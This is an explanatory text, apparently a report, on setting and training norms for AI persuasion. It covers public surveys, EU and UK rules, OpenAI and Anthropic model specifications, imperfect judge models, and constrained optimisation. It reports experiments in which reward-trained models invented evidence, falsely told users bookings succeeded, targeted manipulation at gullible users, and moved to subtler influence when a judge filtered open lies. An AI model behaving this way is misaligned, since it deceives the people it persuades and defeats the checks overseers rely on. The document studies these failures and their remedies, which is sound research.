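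The European list also included open messages in cinemas against smoking and overeating, which were more popular than the subliminal version. Both versions had the same purpose and setting, so the most likely reason for the difference is that people dislike influence they can't detect.

Approval also varied by country and was markedly lower in Hungary and Denmark than in the other four European countries. In *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017) surveyed eight countries outside Europe or on its edge and found strong majority support everywhere except Japan, with especially high approval in China and South Korea. A developer that based its norms on such surveys would have to either set different standards for different countries or apply one standard that people in some countries would find too strict or too lax.

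Trust may explain part of this variation. *Trusting Nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2019) found that, in five countries, people with more trust in public institutions were more likely to approve of nudges. This correlation doesn't show that gaining people's trust would make them approve, but it suggests that the results for governments may not carry over to companies. Someone who accepts a frightening letter from a public clinic might object to the same letter from a firm that sells the test.

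The surveys mildly support the clinic's message C, which is graphic but true. In the US, 74% approved of mandatory graphic warnings on cigarette packets. A road-safety campaign with vivid and sometimes graphic images was among the popular policies on the European list. Public opinion gives the clinic little reason to ban all frightening messages, though it doesn't establish that message C is acceptable.

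### Approval in principle and experience in practice

A person can approve of a policy and still dislike being subject to it. Someone who doesn't smoke may support graphic cigarette warnings because other people will have to look at them. The share of people who objected to the home energy reports also depended heavily on how researchers measured it.

The wording of the questions probably also raises approval. A description such as "a campaign to reduce deaths from distracted driving" states a good purpose but leaves out the cost, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Respondents never had to choose between a gentle campaign and a harsh one that saved more lives, which is the choice the clinic faces with B and C. They also could only approve or disapprove. If 74% approve and 26% don't, the 26% might slightly prefer plain packets or might find the pictures unbearable.

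Hypothetical questions can also exaggerate objections. A default sounds more sinister when a researcher explains how it works than it feels to someone filling in a form, and few people who encounter one think about it. When the influence is hidden, though, it is more reasonable to interpret the survey as measuring the objection people would have if they knew what was going on than as overstating how much they mind.

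The main advantage of a survey over a complaint record is that the clinic could ask people who know that message D's statistic is invented whether a clinic should send it. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error would be at most about three percentage points.

Such a survey can help a developer decide what the rule should be, but nobody can run a new survey for each of the thousands of texts a model writes during training. The developer has to turn the public's answers into a written rule and use it to score each text.

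### Laws and advertising rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". But the ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

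The ban applies only if every condition holds, so a deceptive message can fall outside it. Message D deceives patients and brings in some who would otherwise have stayed at home. But if the test is safe and useful, it probably does them no significant harm, so Article 5 would probably not prohibit D. That could change if the test often led to unnecessary operations. Other laws on misleading practices might prohibit D either way.

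The article is also ambiguous about intent. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must mean to manipulate, but the ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether the ban applies to a model that learned to manipulate from an outcome reward without anyone asking it to.

Under rule 4.2 of the UK's code for non-broadcast advertising, advertisements "must not cause fear or distress without justifiable reason", and any justified fear should not be excessive. The rule also forbids using a shocking claim or image "merely to attract attention". The code separately bans advertisements that materially mislead, whether or not they cause fear.

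If the code covers the clinic's reminders, C passes the first part of the fear rule fairly easily, since getting people tested for a disease is a good reason to mention what the disease does. It is harder to say whether the fear is excessive. One sensible test is whether a milder message would bring in as many patients, but to apply it a judge would need attendance figures for other versions as well as the text of C.

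### Rules that developers write for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 version has five levels, from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override, rules from OpenAI's system messages, rules from developers, rules from users, and guidelines that context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

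He also found no change to the "red lines", the principles OpenAI says it will uphold wherever people use its models. One of them is that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The rule has no exceptions, even for good results. It is unclear from the Spec whether "targeted or scaled" also limits the ban on manipulation. If it does, a single manipulative letter might not count, but manipulative letters from a model to every patient of a clinic probably would.

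The 2025 rule against lying was weaker in form, because it was a default that an explicit instruction could override. The model was not to mislead users, developers or third parties, including by telling white lies or omitting important facts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and the chatbot does so. OpenAI added that misleading people with a model's outputs might break its usage policies, which bind the customer, not the model. Under this rule, a model could not invent the statistic in D on its own initiative, but it might do so if a clinic explicitly ordered it to.

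The same version barred the model from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and listed selective emphasis among the forbidden methods. The bookshop assistants used selective emphasis when they added caveats mainly to books that nobody was promoting. But their agenda came from the shop, so this rule would not clearly have stopped them. OpenAI also allowed most persuasion that a user requested.

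The October 2026 revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Care covers recipients as well as users, so a model writing for a clinic should presumably respect the standards of medical communication.

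*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The new rulebook also covers objections that arise only on reflection, such as when a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made.

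Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) holds the company's model, Claude, to a nearly absolute standard of honesty that rules out even white lies. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. That last condition fits C well, because an appeal to fear is then acceptable only if the disease warrants fear.

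These standards govern what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a persuasive essay on request does not count as lying. If someone asks for help deceiving a third person, the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm applies, and Anthropic wants the model to weigh the values at stake. A rule can therefore be nearly absolute for the model's own claims and still allow trade-offs when the model drafts text for someone else.

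| Rule | Form | Message C (graphic but true) | Message D (invented statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban that applies only above a threshold of harm | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban, unless significant harm is likely |
| UK code on fear and distress | Reason weighed against distress | Acceptable if the fear is not excessive | Relevant only if the statistic frightens people |
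| UK code on misleading advertising | Ban that applies if the falsehood is material | Acceptable | Breaks the rule |
| OpenAI's red line on manipulation | Absolute | Depends on the definition of manipulation | Breaks the rule if deception counts as manipulation |
| OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying | Default that an explicit instruction can override | Acceptable | Breaks the rule unless the clinic orders it |
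| Anthropic's standards for Claude | Nearly absolute for its own claims, weighed when it helps others | Acceptable if the fear is accurate and relevant | Breaks the rule as Claude's own claim |

A developer who adopted only one of these rules could easily get the wrong result. Article 5 might allow D, and the UK rule on fear was never meant to cover it. The ban on misleading advertising prohibits D but does not limit how much distress C may cause.

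### Turning a rule into a score

Training requires a number for each output, and these rules don't provide one. The usual solution is to break the rule into a checklist of questions that a person or another language model can answer. For the clinic's ban on made-up facts, the judge could list every factual claim in a reminder and look for each one in a fact sheet approved by the clinic's doctors. The reminder would get a norm score of 1 if any claim is missing from the sheet and 0 otherwise.

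The form of a rule affects how hard it is to score replies against it. An absolute ban needs only a yes-or-no judgment. A threshold such as "significant harm" requires an estimate of harm and a cut-off, and replies just below the cut-off then score the same as harmless ones. A rule that weighs distress against a good reason requires the judge to score both, and someone has to decide how good a reason must be to justify a given amount of distress. Some harms also build up over many messages. A companion app's hint that the user will miss something may be trivial once but harmful if repeated every night, and a judge that scores single replies would give it the same score each time.

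Examples help judges apply vague words consistently if the examples are hard enough. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because several considerations support the same answer. A judge who learned from such cases that an invented cure is unacceptable would still not know what to do with C.

Developers already use their documents in this way, at least for testing. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of test prompts for each principle, which models helped write and experts reviewed. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, where Claude uses it to construct many kinds of synthetic data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. A rule can therefore shape a model through examples as well as through a score.

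Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against developers' published specifications. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can have a good average and still be weak on the rule that matters most for persuasion.

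### Missed violations and false alarms

A judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about an acceptable output. Suppose the clinic's model writes 1,000 draft reminders, of which 50 contain an invented fact. The judge catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags 8% of the honest drafts. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with an invented fact | 45 | 5 | 50 |
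| Honest draft | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Most of the flagged drafts are honest, even though the judge is right about 92% of the time, because honest drafts are so much more common. The judge's raw figures would also mislead the clinic about its model. They suggest that 12.1% of drafts break the rule, when the true share is 5%. If the clinic knows the judge's error rates from a sample that people have checked, it can correct for them:

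true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.121 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.05. The same correction matters for audits of published models. If a score of 79% were the share of answers passed by a judge with these error rates, the true share would be about 84%.

Errors also weaken the penalty in training. Drafts with invented facts receive it 90% of the time and honest drafts 8% of the time, so the average difference between them is only 82% of the full penalty. A developer could compensate with a larger penalty if the errors were random, but they usually aren't.

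Suppose that 40 of the 50 bad drafts contain an invented percentage and the other ten contain an invented quotation from a doctor. The judge catches 39 of the percentages but only six of the quotations, still 45 out of 50 in total. Training then discourages invented percentages much more strongly than invented quotations. If the model ends up inventing only quotations, the same judge will miss 40% of its violations instead of 10%.

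False alarms can be just as one-sided. A cautious judge might flag honest drafts mainly when they contain numbers, and the model would learn to leave numbers out. The clinic could then get fewer patients, since fear appeals seem to work better when they explain that the recommended action is effective, and a true statistic is often the clearest way to do that.

If the judge reports a probability p that a draft contains an invented fact, the clinic can choose how cautious to be. The expected harm of passing the draft is p times the harm of a missed violation, and the expected harm of flagging it is (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If the clinic thinks a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag every draft with p above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Even a clinic that regards its ban as absolute has to choose a threshold, because it can be sure of catching every violation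 only by flagging every draft with p above zero.

Choosing drafts by predicted attendance makes missed violations more serious than they appear in the table. Only five of the 879 passing drafts, about 0.6%, contain an invented fact. But suppose the clinic sends the ten drafts with the highest predicted attendance, and inventing a fact raises the prediction enough to put all five among them. Half of the messages patients receive would then be dishonest. A random sample of 100 passing drafts would probably include one bad draft or none, so the clinic should have people check the drafts with the highest predicted attendance first.

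## Training language models to persuade

A developer with a written rule and a judge to apply it can build a norm signal into training. Several teams have trained models to persuade and counted how often the models broke such rules. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reported the most detailed of these experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small models to win convictions in simulated trials, first with an outcome reward alone and then with several remedies for the misconduct it produced.

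### A courtroom game with fixed evidence

In most tests of persuasion, a model can bring in any fact, so obscure facts are hard to distinguish from invented ones. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each game has a description of the charge and a numbered list of evidence. The model in training plays the prosecutor, who can see the list, and a second model plays the juror, who cannot. Any specific fact that appears in neither the charge nor the list is an invention.

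The prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words in each of three rounds. After each round, the juror reports how likely it thinks the defendant is to be guilty. A neutral juror starts at 50%. A stubborn juror starts at 10%, with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. The prosecutor's reward is

final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score encourages the model to set out its reasoning and argument correctly. If a stubborn juror ends at 70%, the prosecutor earns 0.6 plus the small format term. The model makes several attempts at each case, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The team trained on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing.

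The prosecutors were versions of Qwen3, an openly available model from Alibaba, with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. A newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters played the juror and checked the prosecutor's arguments for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues treat 31 of these as acceptable, including appeals to logic and evidence, but also time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt. Of the 11 forbidden strategies, four distort the facts, such as by inventing or misrepresenting evidence, and seven are coercive, such as making threats, misstating the burden of proof or dictating what the juror should believe. These rules would allow the clinic's message C, which is graphic but true, and forbid message D, which contains an invented statistic.

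### Higher belief and more invented evidence

Training with the outcome reward made the models much more persuasive. The average increase in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the juror's final belief rose from about 59% to about 96%.

Both models also broke the rules more often. The number of different forbidden strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented, but the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model invented at least one claim in nearly every game against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games for a version trained against a neutral juror.

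In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained prosecutor mostly used the real evidence, and the juror's belief rose to 45%. In the second round, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed. In another case, the juror's belief had already reached 92% when the prosecutor invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession to win the remaining 8%.

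The misconduct carried over to two conversations that the models had not trained on, both designed by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. Training on the trials more than doubled the number of claims that the 8-billion-parameter model invented in these conversations.

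### Honest arguments also paid

Wei and colleagues then examined which strategies were associated with higher belief. They collected 8,800 games in which the prosecutor had received various instructions, including some that permitted only one strategy. They adjusted for case difficulty, model and type of instruction. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations with belief, but several acceptable strategies, including logical appeals, also had positive associations.

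These are correlations, and the prosecutor often used several strategies in one game, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. They do suggest that the reward favoured persuasive arguments whether or not they were honest. Invention plausibly rose because a prosecutor who has used all the evidence in the record can still make up more. This would also explain why the prosecutor invented more when facing the stubborn juror, who demanded more proof.

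Some of the inventions seem to have been mistakes. The team asked the models whether their own invented claims were facts about the case. Later in training, the inventions became easier to recognise, but the models became worse at recognising them. They also made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than in a fresh conversation. A model that accepts its own invention as true isn't lying in the usual sense, but this makes no difference to the juror or to a patient who receives message D.

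### Instructions and clean demonstrations

The simplest remedy was to list the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions. Before any further training, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to imitate 614 games in which the auditor had found no misconduct. Training on games from the model's own earlier attempts reduced forbidden strategies by 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger. Training on games from GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reduced them by 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

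These improvements faded once the team resumed training on belief alone, which gave the models no reason to follow the rules. The models quickly returned to forbidden strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one game, a prosecutor with the full list of rules wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then told the juror about a letter, made up the letter's date, and claimed falsely that it had been checked against estate records. It also said the letter came a week before the assault, though the dates it gave were two days apart.

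### A penalty for each forbidden strategy

As the next remedy, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that the auditor found in a game. Against a stubborn juror, a forbidden strategy therefore had to raise the juror's final belief by more than 30 percentage points to increase the reward. They had defined good persuasion as maximizing the gain in belief while keeping conduct above a set standard, but they trained with this fixed penalty instead.

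| Training with the penalty | Fall in forbidden strategies | Rise in belief gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, rules only | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, rules only | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The penalty reduced misconduct by more than half, but it also made the models less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. Training on belief alone, though with simpler instructions, had increased the gain in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Some of this loss is unavoidable if inventions persuade jurors. The rest may come from the models exploring too little, since those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini became both more honest and more persuasive under the penalty. Examples from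 the model's own earlier attempts made little difference under the penalty.

In the case of the sailor's clothes, the model with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples relied on the discovery of the clothes under a bed and the defendants' false denials. It produced no confession or video. The juror's belief reached 35% after the first round and 82% after the second, when the juror voted to convict. The researchers chose this example, so it isn't evidence of how often honest arguments succeed.

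Abdulhai and colleagues used a different norm signal, which scores the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's strategies. After each reply from the seller, a model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house, such as whether it has a garage. The score is the distance between those beliefs and the truth, so it can detect a misleading impression even when every statement is true. Of the five measures of deception they compared, this one agreed best with human judgments. Training a model to lower this score reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions.

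The clinic could use this method if it knew the relevant facts. It could show each draft to simulated patients, ask how likely they think the test is to find the disease, and compare their answers with the true figure.

### Teaching the model to recognise inventions

If the prosecutor models invent evidence partly by mistake, teaching them to recognise invented evidence might help. Wei and colleagues trained the models to classify statements about a case as true or false, while continuing to reward them for being believed. Real evidence averaged about 33 words and invented evidence about 10, so a model could have classified the statements by length. The team therefore added paraphrases of real evidence and copies with one detail changed.

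Training the models to recognise inventions made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalty reduced misconduct without making them much better at recognising inventions. A high score on a fact-checking test therefore doesn't show that a model will write honestly when dishonesty is rewarded. But the team trained recognition without the penalty, so training gave the models no incentive to leave out inventions they recognised. Combining recognition training with the penalty might work better than either alone.

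### Why coercion fell more than distortion

The penalty mainly reduced coercive strategies and had less effect on distortion. Wei and colleagues did not test why, but the design of their game suggests several likely explanations.

Invented evidence probably helped the prosecutor more than rhetoric such as "I urge you to update your belief". The researchers had told the juror to discount rhetoric, demand specific proof, and accept any evidence the prosecutor revealed as true. A prosecutor that drops an invented confession loses its best evidence, whereas it can drop a rhetorical line and keep the rest of its argument.

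The penalty also applied only once per strategy in each game, so six inventions drew the same penalty as one. The table illustrates the possible effect, using hypothetical beliefs for a juror who starts at 10% and leaving out the format term.

| Argument | Final belief | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest, but tells the juror what to believe | 65% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
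| One invention | 85% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Six inventions | 95% | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With the penalty, coercion or a single invented claim no longer makes an argument score higher than the honest one, but six invented claims still do. Subtracting 0.3 for each invented claim would fix this. It would take the developer little extra work, because the auditor has already listed the claims.

Distortion is also harder to detect. The auditor can recognise a threat from the text alone, but to find a fabricated claim it must compare each claim with the evidence. Wei and colleagues found that it couldn't do this reliably when they only asked it to look for fabricated evidence. They gave it a more detailed procedure that excluded doubtful cases, so some distortion probably escaped the penalty.

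The prosecutor's confusion may also have contributed, since a model can more easily learn to avoid threats than inventions it mistakes for facts. The counting method may explain part of the difference too. The researchers counted distinct strategies, and their list has seven coercive ones but only four distortive ones, so the coercion count had more room to fall.

### Sales, votes and engagement

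El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience has similar effects. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, each model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

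The models were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked 1,024 new messages for each task. The table gives results before and after the second version of the training. A model that had not improved would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Goal | Model | Contests won | Messages with false or misleading claims | Other flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
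| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Engagement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Engagement | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |

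Harm usually rose with success, but most of the increases were small. The clearest was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches in 1,024, which could easily be noise, because GPT-4o's three checks of the untrained model's pitches had rated between 1.8% and 2.5% of them misleading. Llama's social media posts were an exception to the pattern and became more accurate.

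The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen under the other version of the training. The checks were also crude. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any figure that was not in the source, even a true one the model knew. The check for populism looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which many voters wouldn't consider harmful.

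Misleading claims can't account for much of the gain in sales. Even if they had raised the flagged Llama pitches from winning half their contests to winning all of them, they would have added only 1.3 of the 5.9 points by which the win rate rose. A developer could therefore probably discard the flagged pitches and keep most of the gain, unless GPT-4o missed many others. In the courtroom, nearly every game contained an invention, so the same filter would remove almost all of the games.

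El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. The first audience had short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, while the second had only details such as age and income. The models again became more successful, and populist language and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. But the average change in election disinformation was zero, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The side effects of an outcome reward seem to depend on the audience.

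They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices, participants said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. This 6.2-point advantage is close to the 5.9 points in simulation, though all the choices came from only 38 people. The test shows that simulated customers can be good predictors of what appeals to real ones. It didn't measure whether the pitches misled anyone or whether buyers would have objected later.

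### Training on users' approval

The reward can also come from the person the model might harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model to write more like it had in the highest-rated ones and less like it had in the lowest-rated ones.

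The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests, but it began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. It told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea, and it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of medicine. When a booking system failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated good news more highly.

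All of these simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. The researchers therefore made only some users susceptible and gave the model notes about each user's character. Even when 2% were susceptible, the model learned to treat them differently. One user had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model gave him sensible advice about anger if the notes described him as independent, but if they described him as gullible, it told him to assert his dominance and said his wife should be more submissive.

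This targeting makes the harm hard to find. A random check of 50 conversations would miss every susceptible user about 36% of the time. The targeted model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. If the clinic let its model read patients' records, the model could learn to send message D only to the patients most likely to believe it. D would then barely change the clinic's average objection rate.

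Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used another model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the judge worked best in every setting. In the booking test, the judge stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. When the system failed for a user who wanted film festival tickets, the model suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring. The judge did not flag this advice. A norm signal that covers only open lies can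 therefore push a model towards influence that is harder to notice, much as the shop assistants who hid their intent drew fewer reports of bias.

### Simulated recipients and model judges

All these experiments trained models on simulated recipients, who can be easier or harder to fool than people. The juror in the courtroom game never heard a defence lawyer and could not check the evidence. A patient who trusts a letter from a clinic is in a fairly similar position, though a juror in a real trial is not. Social media users can often look up a claim or read a correction, so a model trained on their reactions might gain less from inventing facts.

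The results also depend on which model simulates the person being persuaded. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to win agreement in settings such as healthcare and financial advice. It won full agreement in 52% of test conversations when a Qwen model played that person, 75% when GPT-5.6 Luna did, and 45% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A developer who relies on simulated people could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's effect on real people.

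According to Williams and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince real people of wrong answers. This is some evidence for the general concern, but not for the size of any effect in the simulations.

The courtroom experiment used one Qwen model as the juror, the auditor and the source of the penalty. If that model has a blind spot, it could accept a made-up claim as the juror and miss it as the auditor, which would make the results look better than they were. The trained prosecutors showed similar patterns with a different model as the juror, which makes it less likely that they had only learned what persuades one particular juror. People who reviewed the audits of 30 games agreed with 95% of the verdicts, but they saw the auditor's verdicts first, and none of the games came from the models trained on belief alone, which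 made up the most claims.

The trained models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and far weaker than today's leading models. A stronger model might find more honest arguments in the same evidence and invent fewer, but it might also invent evidence that is harder to detect. Greater ability doesn't guarantee honesty, since the newer version of GPT-4o in the political conversations was more persuasive but less accurate. Wei and colleagues also cite a July 2026 test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, used misaligned strategies to get lower prices from suppliers in a simulated business.

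None of these experiments combined an outcome reward with a separate objection signal. Liu and colleagues came closest. After each of the persuader's messages, they asked the simulated person questions such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader when the answers improved. They describe how to also ask whether the person feels pressured and penalize the persuader when that pressure increases, but they didn't use this penalty. Training with it might make the persuader gentler, or might teach it to apply pressure that the simulated person doesn't notice.

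## Combining signals by weighted sum or by constraint

Weighted sums and constraints are the usual ways to combine an outcome reward with an objection signal. With the clinic's figures, both can select message D, which contains the invented statistic.

### A fixed price for objections

The clinic's weighted sum is

score = attendance − w × objections,

with both signals counted per hundred patients. The weight w is the number of extra visits that would make up for one extra objection. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe setting such weights by hand and keeping them fixed throughout training as common practice for large models.

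| Message | Score | w = 1 | w = 3.5 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 30 − 2w | 28 | 23 | 22 |
| B (informative) | 36 − 4w | 32 | 22 | 20 |
| C (graphic but true) | 42 − 30w | 12 | −63 | −78 |
| D (invented statistic) | 45 − 6w | 39 | 24 | 21 |

D scores highest when w is below 3.75, and A scores highest when w is above 3.75. B never scores highest, because it outscores D only when w is above 4.5 and outscores A only when w is below 3.

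On a graph with objections along the bottom and attendance up the side, the straight line from A to D passes through 37.5% attendance at 4% objections. B has the same objection rate but only 36% attendance, so it lies below the line. A weighted sum never selects a point below a line that joins two others, whatever the weight.

The arithmetic is correct. If the clinic sent A to half its patients and D to the other half, 37.5% would attend and 4% would object, which is better than B on attendance and equal on objections. The clinic should still prefer B because the mixture would give half the patients a false statistic, which neither signal measures.

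The weight also depends on how the training algorithm scales the signals. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, compares several outputs for the same request by subtracting the group's average score from each output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues show that if the developer adds the signals before this step, changing one weight also changes how strongly training responds to every other signal. They recommend standardising each signal separately before adding them. In a simple grid game, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, this kept models closer to the limits the researchers had set, with equal or better performance.

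When signals are standardised separately, their relative weight depends on which messages are being compared. In the clinic's figures without C, the graphic message, attendance has a standard deviation of 6.2 points and objections one of 1.6. A weight of 1 on the standardised signals is then equivalent to w = 3.77, and A, the plain reminder, narrowly wins. Adding C changes the standard deviations to 5.8 and 11.3, so the same weight is equivalent to w = 0.51, and D, the false message, wins. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

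### A limit and its multiplier

Instead of choosing a price, the clinic could decide that at most 5% of patients may object on average. The problem is then to

maximise average attendance, subject to average objections ≤ 5.

The usual way to solve it is to form the Lagrangian,

L = attendance − λ × (objections − 5),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price per unit of violation that cannot be negative. Training adjusts the model to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that, under standard conditions, a constrained problem is equivalent to finding the model that does best against the least favourable multiplier. If objections exceed 5%, a larger λ always makes L worse. If they are below 5%, the least favourable multiplier is zero and L is just attendance. A model can therefore do well against every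 multiplier only by respecting the limit.

For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the weighted sum with w = λ plus a constant. The difference is that the developer chooses the limit and training finds the price. An algorithm in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) does this by starting each multiplier at zero and repeating a short cycle. The model writes a batch of outputs, the algorithm measures each signal's average and updates the multiplier, and the model then takes a training step on the combined signals. For the clinic, the multiplier's update would be

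new λ = max(0, λ + η × (objections − 5)),

where η sets the size of the step. The price rises while objections are over the limit and falls while they are under it.

The table shows this cycle with η = 0.5. For simplicity, the model in the table switches completely to the best message for the current λ, whereas real training would move it gradually.

| Round | λ | Message sent | Objections | Change in λ |
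|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | 6% | +0.5 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.5 to 3.5 | D | 6% | +0.5 each round |
| 9 | 4.0 | A | 2% | −1.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | D | 6% | +0.5 |
| 11 | 3.0 | D | 6% | +0.5 |
| 12 | 3.5 | D | 6% | +0.5 |
| 13 | 4.0 | A | 2% | −1.5 |

From round 10 onwards, the model repeatedly sends D for three rounds and A for one. The average over these rounds solves the constrained problem, with 75% of patients receiving D, which contains a false statistic, and 25% receiving A. This produces 5% objections and 41.25% attendance, the highest attendance of any mixture within the clinic's limit.

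The multiplier for this solution is 3.75, the value at which A and D have equal scores. It is also the number of visits per hundred patients the clinic would gain by raising the limit from 5% to 6%, which would let it send D to everyone.

### Does the training settle?

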